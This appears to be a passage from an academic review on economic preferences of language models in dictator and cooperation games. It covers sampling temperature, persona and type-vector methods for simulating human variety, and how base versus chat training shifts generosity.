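The spread across runs also depends on a setting. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, then draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this rule is exactly a random-utility model. The logits serve as the utilities in the logit formula, and the temperature τ is the scale of the noise, so halving τ doubles the precision.

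If an even split of $10 has a logit 2 higher than keeping everything, the model splits evenly 88 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98 percent of the time at 0.5. The standard deviation of its gifts falls from $1.62 to $0.66, although the logits are the same. At a temperature of zero, it always splits evenly, so the standard deviation is zero.

Models also differ in how strongly utility affects their logits. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investment portfolios at a temperature of 1. They estimated each model's risk aversion and a scale κ that converts utility into logits. Risk aversion varied nearly fourfold between models, but κ varied almost fortyfold, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B. When one portfolio's utility is 3 units higher than the other's, Llama picks it 53 percent of the time and Gemma 99 percent. The precision γ in a fitted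 utility function equals κ divided by the temperature τ, so it depends on both the model and the temperature the researcher chose. These estimates come from choices about risk, and κ could be different for choices about giving.

The equivalence is exact only when the answer is a single token. A model that reasons first samples many tokens before it chooses, and each can affect the choice, so halving the temperature may not double the precision.

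A low temperature can't explain every narrow result. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4 gave exactly half in all 30 of Mei and colleagues' dictator sessions, which suggests that its probability of splitting evenly was about 90 percent or higher.

### Evidence for a single type

Models from different companies often make the same choice in the dictator game. GPT-4, GPT-4o and most of the other flagship models of mid-2024 split the money evenly, and eight of the ten open-weight models that Cook and colleagues tested gave about half when they played the dictator themselves. Only about 17 percent of people give exactly half.

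Some experiments also find no selfish peak among chat models. About 36 percent of human dictators give nothing, but each of the eight models Li and Shirado tested gave at least 28 percent of its endowment on average. The chance that eight randomly chosen people would all give something is only about 3 percent. However, the eight models were four related pairs, and the chance for four people is 17 percent.

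The averages of those eight models have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Among human subjects in the MobLab data, the standard deviation is about 23 points, averaged over several games. Eight people drawn at random from a population with that spread would rarely have a standard deviation below 11 points.

Jackson and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with 1,734 people who had each played at least five game roles. Without a persona, GPT-4.1's choices in most roles were concentrated on one or two points. Only 30 people made choices that differed from GPT-4.1's by an average of at most 10 percent of the available range. Any fixed set of choices would match only some people, but GPT-4.1's matched less than 2 percent.

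### Evidence against a single type

Polachek and colleagues' ten models gave between 0 and 49 percent as dictators. The mean of the models' averages was 25 percent and the standard deviation was 18 points, much like those of a group of ten human subjects. The experiment's instructions hinted at giving little, and some models followed the hint much more than others. Models may agree on an even split mainly when the prompt gives them no reason to choose another.

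Some models were selfish even without such a hint, including Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick in Cook and colleagues' game. Offers to people in the ultimatum game varied even more, from 18 to 83 percent across the six models Araujo and Uhlig tested. Affonso found that models became more alike in competitive games, but that how much they cooperated differed by developer and generation.

The behavior of individual models is also a problem for the claim, because a type should be fairly stable. The models that Horton and colleagues tested behaved differently when asked to, and GPT-5.1's gifts changed with the size of the pot. The models in Abels and colleagues' study were generous in preference tests but selfish in social dilemmas.

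A typical chat model therefore gives similar answers each time it gets the same prompt, while people given the same instructions differ widely from one another. The model's answers vary a lot when the prompt changes. An even split seems to be a common default answer to a plain question about dividing money, and there is only weak evidence that chat models share a type beyond that.

### Personas as a source of variety

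Several researchers have tried to make one model's behavior vary as people's does by giving it different characters. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) wrote 15 role prompts for GPT-3.5, three for each of five groups. The altruistic roles included a selfless philanthropist, and the selfish roles included a cunning strategist. They combined each role with 30 random sets of surface features, such as capital letters, the partner's pronoun and the order of the options, to create 450 simulated participants.

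The table shows average cooperation on a scale from 0 to 1, with standard deviations in brackets. The prisoner's dilemma lasted six rounds against scripted partners.

| Role | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.44 (0.27) | 0.67 (0.37) |
| Cooperative | 0.38 (0.23) | 0.62 (0.37) |
| Control | 0.18 (0.27) | 0.56 (0.37) |
| Selfish | 0.05 (0.19) | 0.41 (0.39) |
| Competitive | 0.03 (0.15) | 0.34 (0.37) |

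The roles changed choices in the expected direction, especially in the dictator game. But if the five groups are weighted equally, differences between them account for only about a third of the variance in that game. The rest comes from differences within groups, including wording, model version and repeated runs. Changing the temperature from 0.1 to 0.6 had very little effect on average cooperation.

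The control group's median in the dictator game was zero. Its prompts described the model as a helpful assistant or a participant in an experiment, or gave it no role. Every dictator prompt also included the sentence "The object is to earn money for yourself", which probably explains much of the selfishness.

Unlike Phelps and Russell, Manning and Horton tried to match a human distribution in *General Social Agents*. Their target was the share of people choosing each option in Charness and Rabin's six dictator games. They gave GPT-4o personas with scores from 1 to 10 for efficiency, self-interest and inequity aversion, and searched 20 sets of three personas for the best mixture. One of the three chosen personas was close to purely selfish, with scores of 10 for self-interest, 1 for efficiency and 2 for inequity aversion.

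The table shows the average gap between the human and simulated shares, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. The last column gives the approximate error of a coin flip, calculated from the human results.

| Human data | Plain GPT-4o | Fitted personas | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games, used for fitting | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| First movers in 20 two-stage games | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
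| Second movers in the same games | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

The fitted personas matched people's choices much better than plain GPT-4o did, but in the dictator games they were barely better than a coin flip. Plain GPT-4o chose the same option almost every time in games where people were divided, so any mixture that moves its answers toward the middle will reduce the error. The second movers' choices are better evidence that the personas captured something about people, because the error there was well below a coin flip's.

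As a control, Manning and Horton replaced the three traits with fondness for a television comedy, passion for taxidermy and swimming ability. The best such mixture did no better than plain GPT-4o in the dictator games, which shows that irrelevant traits don't help. But these traits seem to have barely changed GPT-4o's answers, so the control can't show how much of the improvement came simply from making the answers more varied.

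A further test used eight newly invented three-player games, played by 494 new people. The error fell from 0.259 to 0.206. People were fairly evenly divided in most of these games, so predicting an even split would probably have given a low error here too.

Manning and Horton's main experiment used 1,500 new strategic games and personas that differed in how deeply they reasoned about opponents. With these personas, the predicted probability of people's actual choices was 1.54 times as high as with plain GPT-4o, but only 1.22 times as high as with a uniform guess. This result provides little evidence about generosity.

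### Type vectors

Jackson and colleagues tried to match a larger and more varied set of human data, consisting of 119,147 decisions in ten game roles. They gave GPT-4.1 a type vector, a list of trait scores such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5". The five traits were altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. Using all five gives 3,125 possible vectors.

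Jackson and colleagues first looked for the mixture of vectors that best reproduced the human choices in each role. Three traits were enough to match most of the distributions closely, including their peaks. The best three overall were risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust, although fairness was the best single trait for dictators and ultimatum responders. Because they fitted a separate mixture for each role, the close match shows that GPT-4.1 can produce the full range of choices, but not that the same simulated people would behave like humans across games.

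Matching individuals was harder because one vector had to fit all of a person's choices. The median error fell from 28.8 percent of the available range without a vector to 13.2 percent with one trait, and most of the remaining improvement came from the second and third traits. For 448 of the 1,734 people, no vector came within 10 percent.

Some of the gain comes from having more answers to choose from. A single irrelevant trait, such as a preference for the colour orange or the amount of milk in one's coffee, also improved the fit substantially, because changing its level changed GPT-4.1's choices a little. Adding more irrelevant traits soon stopped helping, and with two or more traits, the economic traits fitted best.

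In the most convincing test, Jackson and colleagues chose each person's vector using all the games but one, then used it to predict that person's choice in the remaining game. The error was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in that game, compared with 1.43 times when the prediction was a randomly chosen person's choice. The 1.11 figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses whichever number of traits worked best in each game, but it suggests that the vectors captured something that carries over between games.

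These vectors use a person's earlier choices. Background information helps much less. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used a collection of experiments covering 208,021 participants. They told models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire answers, where available, but this had almost no effect on how well the models predicted individual choices.

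### Training on human approval

The usual explanation for narrow, generous answers is the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. Developers train the base model on examples of good answers, then train it to produce answers that human raters, or a model of those raters, score highly. Raters probably prefer a proposal to share money fairly to a proposal to keep it all.

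Training of the second kind usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The ideal result of such training is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / s)

Here s is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model keeps everything 60 percent of the time and splits evenly 40 percent of the time, and raters score the even split one point higher. With s at 0.5, the odds of an even split increase by a factor of e², or 7.4, and its probability rises to 83 percent. With s at 0.25, the probability rises to 97 percent. A modest preference among raters can therefore remove most of the peak at keeping everything. A utility function fitted to the new choices would have a lower self-weight, and the spread across runs would be smaller.

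*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reviews earlier work in which training on human feedback made models' outputs less diverse. It also cites an argument that the standard form of this training can target only a distribution with one peak.

Training can change economic preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to be either nearly neutral toward risk or clearly averse to it, and its choices closely matched the target in both cases. In *Social Priors*, a version of OLMo sent a stranger $2.30 before either kind of training, $3.40 after prosocial training and $1.10 after antisocial training. It is still unclear whether ordinary chat training makes models more generous and more alike.

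The main alternative to approval training as an explanation is shared training text. Base models also learn from many descriptions of even splits and of published dictator games, so if this text is the cause, they should already favour an even split. If approval training is the cause, base models should show a cluster of selfish choices that disappears after that training.

### Base and chat versions of the same model

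An early comparison supports the approval explanation. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023), larger GPT models recommended more equal splits in dictator games. Models without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, did not show this trend.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, found the opposite for cooperation in repeated games. It tested seven families of open-weight models at three stages: as base models, after training on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds. The table shows average cooperation rates when the players could see up to 40 past rounds.

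| Game | Base | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation, $2.40 to others per dollar given | 54.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Donation, $1.10 to others per dollar given | 54.3% | 13.4% | 8.7% |
| Public good, 80 cents back per dollar | 59.8% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| Public good, 40 cents back per dollar | 57.2% | 33.7% | 31.4% |

Later training made the models much less cooperative, and most of the change came from the example answers. The base models may not have been altruistic, however, and their choices could have been close to random. They donated at the same rate, near one half, whether each dollar given was worth $2.40 or $1.10 to the others. In a single round, a player who valued the others' payoff at 0.6 times their own would donate only in the first case.

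In single decisions, by contrast, models trained further on preferences or rewards contributed about 9 percentage points more to the public good than models trained only on example answers, but donated about 2 points less. These differences varied a lot between model families. This further training may therefore increase some kinds of one-shot giving without making models more cooperative in general.

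Shapira and colleagues compared how well the base and chat versions of models predict human choices, using 120 pairs. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the base version predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games with two options per player, the chat version was the better predictor about four times as often as the base version. The dictator game is also played once, so these results give no strong reason to expect base models to match people better there.

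Binz and colleagues found that chat models generally predicted human choices slightly worse than their base versions across many kinds of experiment. Reduced randomness can't fully explain this, because accuracy also fell. If chat training only made the most likely answer more certain, that answer would match people's choices just as often as before. The same study found that Centaur, a model trained on human choices, predicted choices in new experiments better than its starting model did. Further training therefore need not make a model less like people, and its effect depends on what it rewards.

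Chat training also shifts different model families in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and chat versions of models on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Chat training moved Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, toward allowing personal preferences, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved toward following norms. The models don't seem to converge on a single character, though the conflicts didn't involve dividing money.

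No published study seems to have fitted a self-weight, or envy and guilt parameters, to the base and chat versions of the same model, so the claim that approval training creates one narrow, generous type is untested. Researchers could test it directly by giving both versions of an open-weight model the same dictator games at several prices of giving. They could read the probability of every split from the logits, as Buchanan and Foster did for portfolios. This would show whether the base model has a selfish peak, and whether later training changes the weight on the other player, the noise in its choices, or both.
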